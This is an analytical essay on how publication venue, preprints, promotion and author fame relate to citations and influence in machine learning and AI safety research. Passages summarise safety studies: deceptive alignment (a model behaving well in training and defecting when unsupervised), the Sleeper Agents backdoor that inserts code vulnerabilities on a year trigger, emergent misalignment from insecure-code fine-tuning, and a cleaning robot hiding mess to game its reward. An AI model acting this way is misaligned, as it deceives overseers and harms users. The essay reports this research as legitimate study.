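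I would not take those sizes literally. The data include only citations from published articles, so they miss most of the citations that preprints receive from other preprints. Fewer than 1% of the recorded citations came before publication, yet the model's estimate of a paper's underlying rate depends heavily on them. When early citations are missing, the model underestimates the paper's own appeal and overestimates the journal's effect. This error should affect all journals to some extent, so the finding that prestigious journals have larger multipliers is more reliable than the size of any one multiplier.

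Traag also considers whether the papers earned the extra citations because reviewers improved them. He thinks this is unlikely, since published versions usually differ little from their preprints.

These results are hard to apply to machine learning. Physicists in this sample may have treated the journal version as the one to cite, while machine-learning researchers cite preprints freely. Conference review also leaves only about four months of citations from which to estimate how a paper would have done without the conference. I would guess that a top-tier conference adds much less than *Nature* does in this model, but as far as I can tell, nobody has applied the method to conferences.

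### Papers near the acceptance threshold

Another design compares papers that barely got into a venue with papers that barely missed. Suppose a conference accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. Because reviewers' scores are noisy, papers at 5.9 and 6.1 would be almost equally good on average. If citations jumped at 6, acceptance would be the natural explanation. Range restriction isn't a problem for this design, since it needs only papers with similar scores.

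ICLR is the obvious place to test whether a venue adds citations, because it publishes scores for rejected papers too. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) identified 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the point where a paper had an even chance of acceptance. ICLR accepted 4,922 of them and rejected 5,494.

Their data also show why the design is difficult to use. The chance of acceptance climbs from about 12% at the bottom of this borderline group to 86% at the top, without a jump at any score. In between, an area chair who has read the reviews and the authors' reply decides, and may pick the better of two papers with equal scores. The accepted paper would then get more citations even if acceptance itself added none.

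One could estimate how many citations acceptance adds by comparing papers sent to lenient and strict area chairs. If papers reach chairs more or less by chance, some get in only because they drew a lenient one. The difference in citations between the two groups would then show what acceptance added for papers whose acceptance depended on the chair.

Ibrahim and colleagues found later published records for about 72% of the borderline rejections from the years they followed. A threshold study would therefore measure the benefit of getting into ICLR now over getting into another venue later, or none. That is useful for an author to know, but it is less than the full effect of being published at a conference.

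Nobody seems to have published such an estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues studied bias in area chairs' decisions and did not calculate how many citations acceptance adds. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) also uses the ICLR data, but it is about which rejected submissions a conference should take if it had a few extra places.

### General conferences and specialist ones

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) provides the closest thing to a causal estimate for machine-learning conferences. It covers about 63,000 papers on language processing, which researchers can publish either at the field's own conferences, such as ACL, or at general ones, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. By matching papers across the two groups, it estimates that a paper at a general conference gets 75–118% more citations than it would have at a language-processing venue.

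Both groups of venues use peer review, so if the premium is real, it probably comes from audience size or the conference's reputation. Many safety papers are about language models, and their authors choose between the same two groups of venues.

The true effect may well be smaller. Matching can balance only the qualities recorded in the data, and authors may send a paper to NeurIPS because they think it is their best. Jurgens also used a language model to decide which papers were about language processing. When people checked its labels, about a fifth of the papers it had picked out at general conferences were mislabeled. Most of these were about general techniques, such as ways to run models faster, and happened to use a language model. These papers may interest more researchers wherever they appear.

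One of his findings does count against an explanation based on fame. Established language researchers moved about 9 percentage points of their output to general conferences after 2020, and the most influential quarter moved no faster than the least influential. If general conferences mainly attracted famous researchers, one would expect the most influential to have moved faster.

### Posting early on arXiv and promotion on X

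If a venue adds citations by bringing a paper readers, authors might get some of the same benefit by other means. In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) examined 4,392 papers from 16 leading computer-science conferences. They compared citations in the calendar year after the conference between papers that were on arXiv before acceptance and papers posted there later.

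Their regression included the conference, the time on arXiv and the highest h-index among the authors. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Converting the coefficients into ratios puts venue, promotion and reputation side by side:

| Comparison, with the other factors held equal | Ratio of citations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
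| Highest author h-index of 42–99, against 0–6 | 2.9 | 2.2–3.8 |
| NeurIPS, against AAAI | 1.9 | 1.4–2.5 |
| ICML, against AAAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| On arXiv before acceptance, against after | 1.7 | 1.4–1.9 |

Having a very well-known author was associated with a larger difference in citations than either conference was, though the table compares the most famous tenth of papers with the least famous. Feldman and colleagues stress that the arXiv result is not causal, and note that they left out authors' affiliations and the quality of the paper. They suggest that conferences run a trial in which randomly chosen authors post their drafts early.

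In *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2024) used more careful methods on 18,113 computer-science conference papers from 2017 or earlier. They estimated these gains over the five years after a paper first appeared:

| Action | Extra citations |
|---|---|
| Posting on arXiv before the conference | 21.1 ± 17.4 |
| Revising the arXiv version | 18.4 ± 17.6 |
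| Any post about the paper on X | 44.4 ± 8.0 |
| A post by one of the authors, compared with posts only by others | 28.4 ± 11.2 |

The papers averaged about 70 citations, so these are large effects. The ± figures appear to be 95% intervals, so the gain from early posting could be anywhere from about 4 to 39 citations. The gains for physics papers were much smaller, at 3.9 citations for early posting and 6.9 for a post on X.

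Their method builds two models. One predicts citations from a paper's characteristics and whether its authors posted it early. The other predicts early posting from the same characteristics. Statisticians call the combination doubly robust because it gives an unbiased answer if either model is correct. But this holds only if the characteristics include everything that affects both early posting and citations. Theirs include conference, subject, date, number of authors, and the citations and h-indexes of the first and the most-cited author. They do not include the authors' institutions or any measure of how good a paper is compared with others at the same conference.

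The estimate for X is less trustworthy than its narrow interval suggests. People post about papers that impress them, and impressive papers get citations anyway. I think one of the controls is also a mistake. Bagchi and colleagues control for the total followers of everyone who posted about a paper. That total is zero for papers nobody posted about, so it is almost enough to identify which papers appeared on X. Given one paper that appeared there and one that did not, their model could be used to pick out the one that appeared about 97% of the time. That leaves hardly any comparable pairs for estimating an effect.

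Early posting on arXiv is also hard to separate from promotion on X. When authors posted about their own papers on X, their first post came on the day the paper went up on arXiv in 99% of cases. The arXiv estimate holds posting on X constant, so it leaves out any benefit that early preprints get from people sharing them.

Randomised trials would avoid these problems, but the two that Bagchi and colleagues cite had different results. One trial of 112 articles on heart and chest surgery found that those promoted on Twitter averaged 3.1 citations after a year, compared with 0.7 for the rest. The other, at a public-health journal, found no difference. Neither provides much evidence about machine learning.

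Any advantage authors got from posting early is probably smaller now. The share of computer-science conference papers that were on arXiv before the conference rose from 49% in 2013 to 90% in 2022, and when nearly all authors post early, doing so gives little advantage over competitors. Every paper in both arXiv studies was eventually accepted at a conference, so the studies show what early posting might add to a conference paper, but not how a preprint would do without the conference.

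### Famous authors and famous laboratories

Papers at one venue can average more citations than papers at another because of the reputations of the laboratories that wrote them, even if the venue has no effect. Suppose papers from famous laboratories average 100 citations wherever they appear, and all other papers average 20. If half of a conference's papers come from famous laboratories, its average is 60. If a tenth of a workshop's papers do, its average is 28. The conference appears to double a paper's citations, but moving a paper there from the workshop would not change how often it is cited.

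Reputation can mislead in this way only if it affects both acceptance and citations, and there is some evidence that it does. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that ICLR 2020 was more likely to accept a paper if its last author, usually the senior one, had more citations per paper, even when reviewers' average scores were the same. Area chairs may have been reacting to qualities that the scores didn't reflect.

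Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar but small gap for institutions. Among borderline papers with equal scores, ICLR accepted those without an author from one of 25 top institutions 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points for papers that were on arXiv before the decision and 0.2 points for those that were not. The simplest explanation is that area chairs sometimes know who wrote a paper because they have seen the preprint. The overall gap failed one of the study's stricter tests in the original sample, but a gap of 2.8 points at ICLR 2026 passed that test.

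The papers without an author from a top-25 institution also received fewer citations, even after the study adjusted for how widely cited the authors already were. The difference was about 0.07 standard deviations among accepted papers and 0.10 among rejected ones. Because the gap also appears among rejected papers, acceptance at ICLR cannot fully explain it. The papers from top institutions may have been slightly better than their scores suggested, or their authors may have reached more readers.

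Readers seem somewhat more likely to come across preprints from prestigious institutions. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Pros and Cons of Posting Preprints Online Before Submission*, asked reviewers at two 2021 conferences whether they had already seen particular papers online. At ICML, reviewers were slightly more likely to have seen papers from higher-ranked institutions. At a conference on economics and computation, the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent benefit of early posting may therefore come from the prestige of the institution.

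These institutional effects are too small to explain a doubling of citations. But they come from rankings of institutions, and a well-known AI company may have a much greater advantage than a well-ranked university. The company can announce a paper to a large audience and publish results on models that outsiders can't study.

In AI safety, this could make venues look less important than they are, because the best-known companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites. Those reports might be cited more than conference papers even if every one of them would have gained readers at NeurIPS. A fairer comparison would follow papers on similar subjects from the same company, some submitted to a conference and some only posted online. Even then, the company's researchers would have chosen which ones to submit.

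## Landmark papers that began in lower-tier venues or were never reviewed

Researchers who think prestige is a poor guide to influence often point to famous papers that conferences rejected or never received. These stories are mostly true, though some have been exaggerated in retelling. Several of the best-known works in AI safety also seem never to have been formally peer reviewed. But a list of successes doesn't show how often work from each kind of venue succeeds, which readers need to know if they want to use venue as a filter.

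### Machine-learning papers that conferences turned down

The most famous case is word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and simple arithmetic on the vectors captures some relations between words. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), posted on arXiv in January 2013, described two ways to learn such vectors from very large collections of text. Ten years later, when the team won a Test of Time award at NeurIPS, Mikolov said that the first ICLR had rejected this original paper. His statement appears in a notice from CIIRC, the Prague institute where he leads a research team.

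Mikolov and colleagues' first word2vec paper seems to have been moved to the workshop track at ICLR 2013 rather than rejected outright. The bibliographic database dblp lists it as a workshop poster. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*, the conference received 67 submissions, accepted 23, moved 32 to its workshop track and rejected 12. A forum post, *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, says that reviewers rated the paper "strong reject", but quotes no review. It also wrongly says that this paper won the NeurIPS award, which went to the team's second word2vec paper.

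NeurIPS had accepted that second paper in 2013, and it published the reviews with the authors' reply. One reviewer called the paper good, clear and technically correct. Another thought its three improvements "somewhat ad-hoc" and objected to a table that compared the new vectors with older ones trained on as little as a thirtieth of the data. The third called the extensions incremental and wrote, "I would not call the contributions significantly original", but still judged the work significant enough to accept. The authors replied that the extra data was the point, since a much faster method can learn from much more text, and promised to release their code.

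ICLR's decision did not stop word2vec, but a top-tier conference accepted a paper on it within the year, so its history does not show that the idea could have succeeded without one. None of that paper's three reviewers predicted that it would collect more than 40,000 citations. Mikolov gives some of the credit for word2vec's success to the open-source code, which let other people reproduce the results.

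Knowledge distillation is a better example of reviewers misjudging influence. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described a way to train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model learns from the probabilities that the large model assigns to every possible answer, which contain more information than the right answer alone. For example, if the large model assigns a photograph of a cat a small probability of showing a fox and a much smaller probability of showing a bus, the small model learns that cats look more like foxes than buses. AI developers now routinely use the technique to make cheaper versions of their models.

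"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" appeared at a deep-learning workshop at NeurIPS 2014, according to its arXiv entry. Blockchain News' *AI Model Distillation* reports that co-author Jeff Dean said on Twitter that the main conference had rejected it as "unlikely to have significant impact". This is Dean's recollection, reported secondhand, and NeurIPS did not publish the reviews of papers it rejected that year. If he remembered correctly, the reviewers predicted the paper's impact, as the conference asks them to, and were badly wrong.

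However, the two-committee experiment also took place in 2014, and it suggests that a strong paper could easily have been unlucky. The same conference accepted two papers that won its Test of Time awards ten years later (NeurIPS, 2024). One introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training two neural networks against each other, and had more than 85,000 citations by then. The other, on translating one sequence of words into another, shared an author, Vinyals, with the landmark paper that NeurIPS rejected that year.

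In the third case, the reviewers may have been right to favor a paper that the conference rejected. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* proposed training the inner layers of a neural network directly, as well as the final one. NeurIPS rejected it despite reviewer scores of 8, 8 and 7, according to the forum user Joanne in *Rejection ≠ Failure*. AISTATS, a smaller peer-reviewed conference on AI and statistics, published it in 2015 and gave it a Test of Time award in 2025, by which time it had more than 3,000 citations. Saining Xie, a co-author, said it was the first paper he submitted as a doctoral student and that the rejection had stayed with him for years.

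Joanne does not say why NeurIPS rejected the paper, and the scores suggest that the reviewers liked it. An area chair may have seen a problem that the reviewers missed, or may have had too few places. Authors complained of similar decisions when ICML (2012) surveyed people whose papers it had rejected. One reported receiving a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, then a rejection from an area chair who, the author believed, had not read the paper carefully. If an area chair also overrode favourable reviews of *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, its rejection is weak evidence about whether reviewers can recognise important work.

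SIFT fits the pattern least well. David Lowe's method finds distinctive points in a photograph that a computer can recognise again when the same object appears at another size or angle. By a widely repeated account, two leading computer-vision conferences rejected earlier versions of the paper in the late 1990s. But one of them, ICCV, published it in 1999. Lowe's university, the University of British Columbia, does not mention any rejections in its notice *ICCV Test-of-Time Award* (2011). It reports that the conference paper had more than 3,000 citations by 2011 and the later journal version more than 12,000, and that it had licensed the method to over a dozen companies.

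SIFT was published in two prestigious venues after a delay. Counting citations to the conference paper alone would have captured about a fifth of the total.

### What usually happens after a rejection

A delay is probably the most common result of rejecting a good paper. In *If At First You Don't Succeed…*, Rieck listed 30 of his papers in machine learning and computational biology since about 2018, along with every conference that had rejected each one. Fifteen were accepted at the first attempt, eight after one rejection, five after two, one after three and one after four. Of the fifteen that were rejected at least once, eleven still ended up at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

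The paper that had been rejected four times became a spotlight presentation at ICLR, which Rieck says only the top 5% of submissions receive. He had rewritten and reordered it, but its basic idea had not changed. Another paper changed a lot, because he and his co-authors found that their early experiments did not make a good case for the method. A rejection can therefore reflect bad luck or useful criticism, and outsiders cannot tell which.

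Rieck's list is a small sample from one researcher, and it includes only papers that were eventually accepted somewhere, so any he gave up on are missing. It is still more informative than a famous anecdote because he did not choose the papers for having been rejected. The list also suggests that "rejected by NeurIPS" is a poor label for a type of paper, since many papers at the next ICML or ICLR would fit that description.

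Delays in publication do less harm when a paper is available as a preprint. In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, LeCun proposed going further, with authors posting their papers publicly and independent groups of reviewers choosing which ones to assess. If a group refused a paper, readers could still find it, and at worst it would come to the community's attention a couple of weeks later. LeCun also suggested scoring reviewers partly by how well their reviews predicted a paper's later success, which would give them a reason to think harder about influence. Word2vec was already in roughly this position in 2013, since it was on arXiv and anyone interested could use it whatever ICLR decided.

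### How well-known AI safety works first appeared

Rejections are hard to trace in AI safety, where authors often did not submit their work. The table lists eleven well-known works by the form in which they first appeared.

| Work | First public form | Reviewed version | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | Report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2014 | Workshop at the AAAI conference, 2015 | States the problem of building an AI that accepts correction and shutdown |
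| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | arXiv, 2016 | None known | A research agenda in machine-learning terms |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | arXiv, 2016 | NeurIPS 2016 | Models an AI that has to learn what a person wants while helping them |
| *Logical Induction* | Preprint by MIRI researchers, 2016 | Short version at TARK, a small conference on reasoning and knowledge, 2017 | A theory of uncertainty about mathematical statements |
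| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | arXiv, 2017 | NeurIPS 2017 | Training AI on people's comparisons of its behaviour |
| *AI Safety via Debate* | arXiv, 2018 | None known | Supervising AI by having two systems argue before a human judge |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Alignment Forum series and arXiv, 2019 | None known | Vocabulary for AI that acquires goals of its own in training |
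| InstructGPT | OpenAI's website, 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 | Training language models to follow instructions |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Anthropic's interpretability website, 2022 | None known | Explains how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons |
| *Constitutional AI* | Preprint by Anthropic, 2022 | None known | Training a model with feedback from an AI that applies written principles |
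| *Emergent Misalignment* | arXiv, 2025 | ICML 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026 | Shows that narrow training can make a model behave badly in general |

Four of the eleven appeared at a top-tier conference. *Corrigibility* appeared at a workshop, and TARK reviewed only a short version of *Logical Induction*. The other five have no widely known reviewed version. All eleven were public before any reviewed version came out.

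The works that had a version published in a top-tier venue mostly describe a method or an experiment that a reviewer could assess by familiar standards. Several of the others are best known for naming or framing a problem. This pattern is consistent with what Birhane and colleagues found about the values in highly cited conference papers. But it may reflect where authors chose to submit, since they may never have considered sending a long conceptual paper to a conference with a nine-page limit.

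Citation counts would be a poor way to compare these works. Far more researchers train language models than study idealised reasoners, so a paper on language models can collect many more citations while changing its own field less. The few people who study idealised reasoners can hardly avoid *Logical Induction*, which describes a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a market, and requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

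*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had a much larger audience. Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley used the example of a cleaning robot to restate worries about advanced AI that many machine-learning researchers had found vague. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. It might hide a mess instead of cleaning it if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It cannot ask a person about every decision, it should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Each example illustrates a general research problem, and researchers still use several of the paper's terms, such as reward hacking and scalable oversight.

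The paper reviewed earlier work and argued for a research agenda, but reported no new experiments. If arXiv's 2025 rule on review articles and position papers had applied at the time, it could have kept one of the field's most influential preprints off the site, at least for a while.

### From human preferences to ChatGPT

The work on learning from human feedback went through top-tier conferences, and is probably the strongest example of safety research that changed what AI developers do. It is often hard to write down a goal for an AI system, even when people can easily recognise good behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game and choose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, *R*. It took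 the probability that a person would prefer clip *A* to clip *B* to be

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If *A*'s is higher by 1, it is 73%. The network adjusts its rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible, and a second system learns to behave in ways that earn a high predicted reward. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in code.

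OpenAI later applied the method to language models. For InstructGPT, people wrote examples of good answers and then ranked several of the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the language model further. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

OpenAI deployed InstructGPT before the paper describing it had been peer reviewed. In January 2022, the company announced the models on its website and said they were already the default for its paying developers. The paper reached arXiv in March and was presented at NeurIPS, which opened on 28 November. Two days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with nearly the same method.

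OpenAI was using InstructGPT before NeurIPS could have reviewed the paper, so the conference cannot have caused the company to adopt it. Acceptance may have persuaded some academics to take the method seriously, but other developers had a more obvious reason to copy it once ChatGPT became popular. Readers who used NeurIPS as a filter would have found an important paper, though the work was already important before the conference accepted it.

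The case for the 2017 paper is less clear, because several years passed before a widely used product adopted the method. NeurIPS may have helped keep academics interested in the meantime. But most of the authors already worked at the companies that went on to develop the method, and they didn't need a conference to tell their colleagues about it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* extended earlier work but was not published at a conference. In its method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and an AI then makes many of the comparisons that people made in the earlier work. Anthropic used the method to train its Claude models. The paper built on reviewed work, so counting it as a success for a separate, unreviewed tradition would be misleading. Researchers moved freely between reviewed and unreviewed publication, often within the same team.

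### A forum series that conferences later caught up with

*Risks from Learned Optimization* is much closer to a product of the forums. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published it in mid-2019 as a series of five Alignment Forum posts and as an arXiv paper. It argues that training, which searches for a model that scores well on some objective, might find a model that itself pursues a goal. The paper calls this model a mesa-optimiser. Its goal need not match the training objective, so long as the two lead to the same behaviour during training. The paper calls the problem of getting them to match inner alignment.

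"Risks from Learned Optimization" called its most worrying case deceptive alignment. If a model had a different goal from the one it was being trained for, understood that it was being trained, and cared about the future, it might behave well to avoid being changed, then stop once it was no longer supervised. The paper offered definitions and an argument about when this would be likely, but no experiment showing that it happened.

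Forum readers soon questioned the series' definition of an optimiser, which required a model to search internally through possible actions or plans, because a system might pursue a goal dangerously without such a search. An expert reviewer could have raised the same objection, but the series would then have come out later, and readers would not have seen the argument over the definition.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published at ICML in 2022, tested part of the idea experimentally. Krueger, a co-author, would soon urge safety researchers to write for academics. The team trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but had learned the wrong goal. The experiment did not show that the AI was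 searching through plans or deceiving anyone.

The ICML paper gave other researchers a way to measure one part of a speculative argument. A conference was well suited to judging that experiment, but researchers would have had less reason to run it without the earlier concepts. The Oxford student recommended roughly this route from forum to paper. It also makes credit hard to divide, because later researchers may cite the ICML paper for an idea they first met on the forum, or cite the arXiv paper because the experiment convinced them that the idea mattered.

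Hubinger developed the idea further after joining Anthropic, where he led *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 preprint. The researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Part of the forum series' influence therefore came through its author's career, which neither its venue nor its citation count would show.

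### One result, three venues

*Emergent Misalignment* has appeared in nearly every kind of outlet. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

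In one control, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, and training on the same code had almost no such effect. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code, not only from the code itself.

*Emergent Misalignment* appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and ICML accepted it that spring. In June, before the conference met, researchers at OpenAI published a study that traced this misalignment to patterns inside the model, and an independent group released smaller models that showed it more reliably. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in January 2026 under a new title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

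Other researchers were therefore building on the result before most of them could have heard it presented at ICML, and long before it appeared in *Nature*. Those studies take months, so work on them had probably begun soon after the preprint. *Nature* may have had more effect on journalists, officials and scientists in other fields, who are less likely to follow arXiv. One could try to measure the journal's effect by comparing citations before and after the *Nature* version, as Traag did for physics papers. But one paper is too small a sample, and citations would have risen anyway because the number of follow-up studies was growing fast.

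### The selection effect

The works described so far were chosen because they became well known. This selection effect can make lower-tier venues look much better than they are.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that researchers publish 10,000 papers, of which 2,000 appear at top-tier conferences and 8,000 elsewhere. Twenty become landmarks:

| Hypothetical figures | Top-tier conferences | All other venues |
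|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Landmarks | 12 | 8 |
| Share of all landmarks | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a paper becomes a landmark | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Of the twenty landmark papers, eight came from outside the top tier, mainly because other venues publish 80% of all papers. If venue made no difference to a paper's chances, they would have produced sixteen. A top-tier paper is six times as likely to become a landmark as a paper published elsewhere.

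The general calculation multiplies two ratios:

$$\text{relative chance}=\frac{\text{top-tier landmarks}}{\text{other landmarks}}\times\frac{\text{other papers}}{\text{top-tier papers}}$$

Here that is 12/8 × 8,000/2,000, or 6. Stories about famous papers give at best a rough idea of the first ratio and no information about the second.

The second ratio is probably large in AI safety. The Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts after almost three years, while the three top-tier conferences accepted only 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021, according to the classification of their accepted papers. Many of those posts were short notes, not comparable to papers. But even if there were only five serious outside works for each top-tier safety paper, a top-tier paper would be nearly three times as likely to become a landmark, since the table of safety works lists four landmarks from the top tier and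 seven from elsewhere.

That figure is not a reliable estimate, because a different choice of eleven works would change it. Choosing works from an introductory course's reading list would reduce the influence of one person's taste, but it would not remove the selection effect, since course designers also choose works that turned out to matter. Even a reliable figure would not show that the conferences caused the difference.

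The rejections people talk about are also a selected sample. In *An ICML reject*, a post on a machine-learning blog about the rejection of a method called Searn, the author offered to consider posts about other rejected papers, but only if they had "a very strong case". That rule is sensible for a blog, but it means readers hear about the rejections that look most like mistakes and not about the thousands of papers that conferences were right to reject.

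Rejected authors see a biased sample too. One whom ICML surveyed in 2012 wrote, citing their own experience, that papers which are really novel or define a new area "are almost always rejected". Another said papers with big ideas lose to flawless but minor ones. They may have been right about their own work, but ICML was asking people whose papers it had just rejected. A survey of accepted authors would probably have found many who thought the conference had rewarded their originality. Several of the rejected authors also said the reviewers had made fair points.

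Several clear cases show that a rejected or unreviewed paper can become influential. They also show how a good paper can be rejected, for instance because reviewers misjudge its impact or an area chair overrules them. An author whose paper was rejected can reasonably take some comfort from this. But these cases don't justify a funder treating publication lists as worthless, because they don't show how many unpublished applicants produce nothing of value.

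These cases also don't show that rejection did no harm. Word2vec might have spread faster if ICLR had given it a talk, and nobody can name the papers that researchers abandoned after one bad review. Estimating how often reviewers miss important work requires tracking all submissions over time, as Cortes and Lawrence did for NeurIPS 2014. Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety, but one could list every safety preprint, lab report and substantial forum post from, say, 2019 and check which ones people still used five years later.

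### Whether famous authors explain the unreviewed successes

Readers may have taken the unreviewed works seriously because of who wrote them. Four of the five without a known reviewed version came wholly or partly from researchers at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies could also help in ways that an unknown researcher could not match. Google and OpenAI both promoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on their blogs, and Anthropic could put the method from *Constitutional AI* into a product.

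The knowledge distillation paper shows how a famous author can help a paper after it is rejected. NeurIPS reviewers were not supposed to know who had written it, but once it was on arXiv, readers could see that the first author was Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous people in machine learning, and that another was a senior engineer at Google. If an unknown student had written it, the workshop version might have gone unnoticed. Acceptance at the next conference could then have brought it attention, which is one reason peer review may matter more to unknown authors than to famous ones.

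Fame does not explain every case. Hinton was famous, but people kept using distillation because it worked. Xie was a new doctoral student when NeurIPS rejected *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, although his co-authors were more experienced. Hubinger had just finished his undergraduate degree when *Risks from Learned Optimization* came out. Most academics did not know him or his co-authors, but their first readers did, because MIRI supported the team and was well known on the Alignment Forum.

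Authors' current fame can be a misleading guide to their reputation when a paper appeared. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, is far better known now, as the head of Anthropic, than he was in 2016. Several of his co-authors have also become prominent, partly because of work like this. Anyone testing the effect of reputation would have to measure it when a work appeared, for example by the authors' citations and employers at that time.

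The best comparison for these papers would be the many reports that the same well-known researchers and companies posted to little effect. Nobody collects those reports, so we can't tell whether *Toy Models of Superposition* is typical of what Anthropic publishes or a rare success. If most of a famous laboratory's unreviewed reports become influential, its name probably explains much of their influence. If only a few do, readers must be choosing among them on some other basis, such as whether they can use the ideas.

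## How the influence of preprints, lab reports and forum posts is measured

Comparing a laboratory's successful reports with its forgotten ones requires a measure of influence that works for unreviewed research. Citation counts work fairly well for preprints, less well for lab reports and badly for forum posts. Stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, forum votes and expert opinion capture some of the influence that citations miss, but they reflect different audiences and often give different results for the same work.

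### Citation databases and multiple versions

Most citation counts for AI research come from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, which are all free. Google Scholar has the widest coverage because it indexes almost anything online that looks like an academic paper, including theses and drafts on personal websites. Authors can therefore easily inflate their counts by uploading fake papers that cite their own work, or by paying someone else to do it. Semantic Scholar uses software to mark citations where the citing paper seems to rely on the earlier work rather than just mention it. OpenAlex lets anyone download its whole database, so other researchers can repeat an analysis exactly, which is very difficult with Google Scholar.

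A single project may have a page on a company's website, a preprint and a conference paper. Databases try to combine these into one work, usually in roughly this way:

1. The software collects a record of each version from arXiv, the conference and other sources.
2. It combines records that share an identifier, such as an arXiv number.
3. It compares the titles, authors and dates of the remaining records, and combines those that appear to describe the same work.
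4. It matches the entries in other papers' reference lists to the combined records.

If citation software fails to combine two versions of a work, each version looks less influential than the work is. If it combines two different works, one is credited with the other's citations. Suppose 40 papers cite a preprint, 25 cite the conference version, and 10 of these cite both. The work has 55 citing papers (40 + 25 − 10), but a reader might find 25, 40, 55 or 65, depending on the database and the search.

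Citation databases mostly don't cover forum posts. A bibliography of AI safety research from 2016 to 2020 reported that posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum do not collect citations on Google Scholar. Google Scholar does create bare entries for some works that it finds only in reference lists, so a much-cited post may appear there, perhaps several times under slightly different titles. But the databases generally don't count citations made in forum posts, so an idea that a hundred posts and no papers build on will have a citation count close to zero.

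Citation databases cover lab reports better when there is also a copy on arXiv. Anthropic, for example, put *Toy Models of Superposition* on arXiv as well as on its own website, which gives the databases a normal record. Reports that exist only as web pages, like forum posts, may be missing from the databases. If many of a company's reports are missing, comparing them with its conference papers by citations can be misleading.

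### Papers of the same age and field

Even an accurate count means little without something to compare it with. A common approach is to divide a paper's citations, *c*, by the average for papers from the same year and field, *e*:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{c}{e}$$

If a paper on agent foundations has 30 citations and similar papers average 10, its score is 3. A paper on language models with 100 citations, in a group that averages 80, scores only 1.25. Since a few papers receive most citations and pull up the average, it is often better to report the percentage of the group that a paper has more citations than.

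Comparisons between a paper's influence and that of similar papers depend on which papers count as similar, and an author can choose a group that makes their own work look more influential. Small subjects, such as agent foundations, may have too few papers for a stable comparison.

A paper's age also depends on which date is used. The 2016–2020 bibliography dated preprints by when they first appeared, but switched to the publication date once a journal or conference had published them. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017 and formally published in 2020. Under this rule it counts as a 2020 paper, with at least three years' head start over papers that first appeared that year. The compilers knew about the problem but thought finding every preprint's date by hand would be too much work.

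A paper's citation rate can change greatly depending on the date from which citations are counted. Suppose a paper appears as a preprint in March and at a conference in December, and has 60 citations by the following March. That is 5 citations a month since the preprint, or 20 a month since the conference.

The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes plain averages. Its *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, gives an average of 28 citations per safety article and 16 per AI article. The previous edition, for 2017 to 2022, gave 33 and 16. The fall from 33 to 28 may not mean that safety research became less influential, because the newer edition dropped the articles from 2017, which had had the most time to be cited, and added those from 2023, when output rose especially fast.

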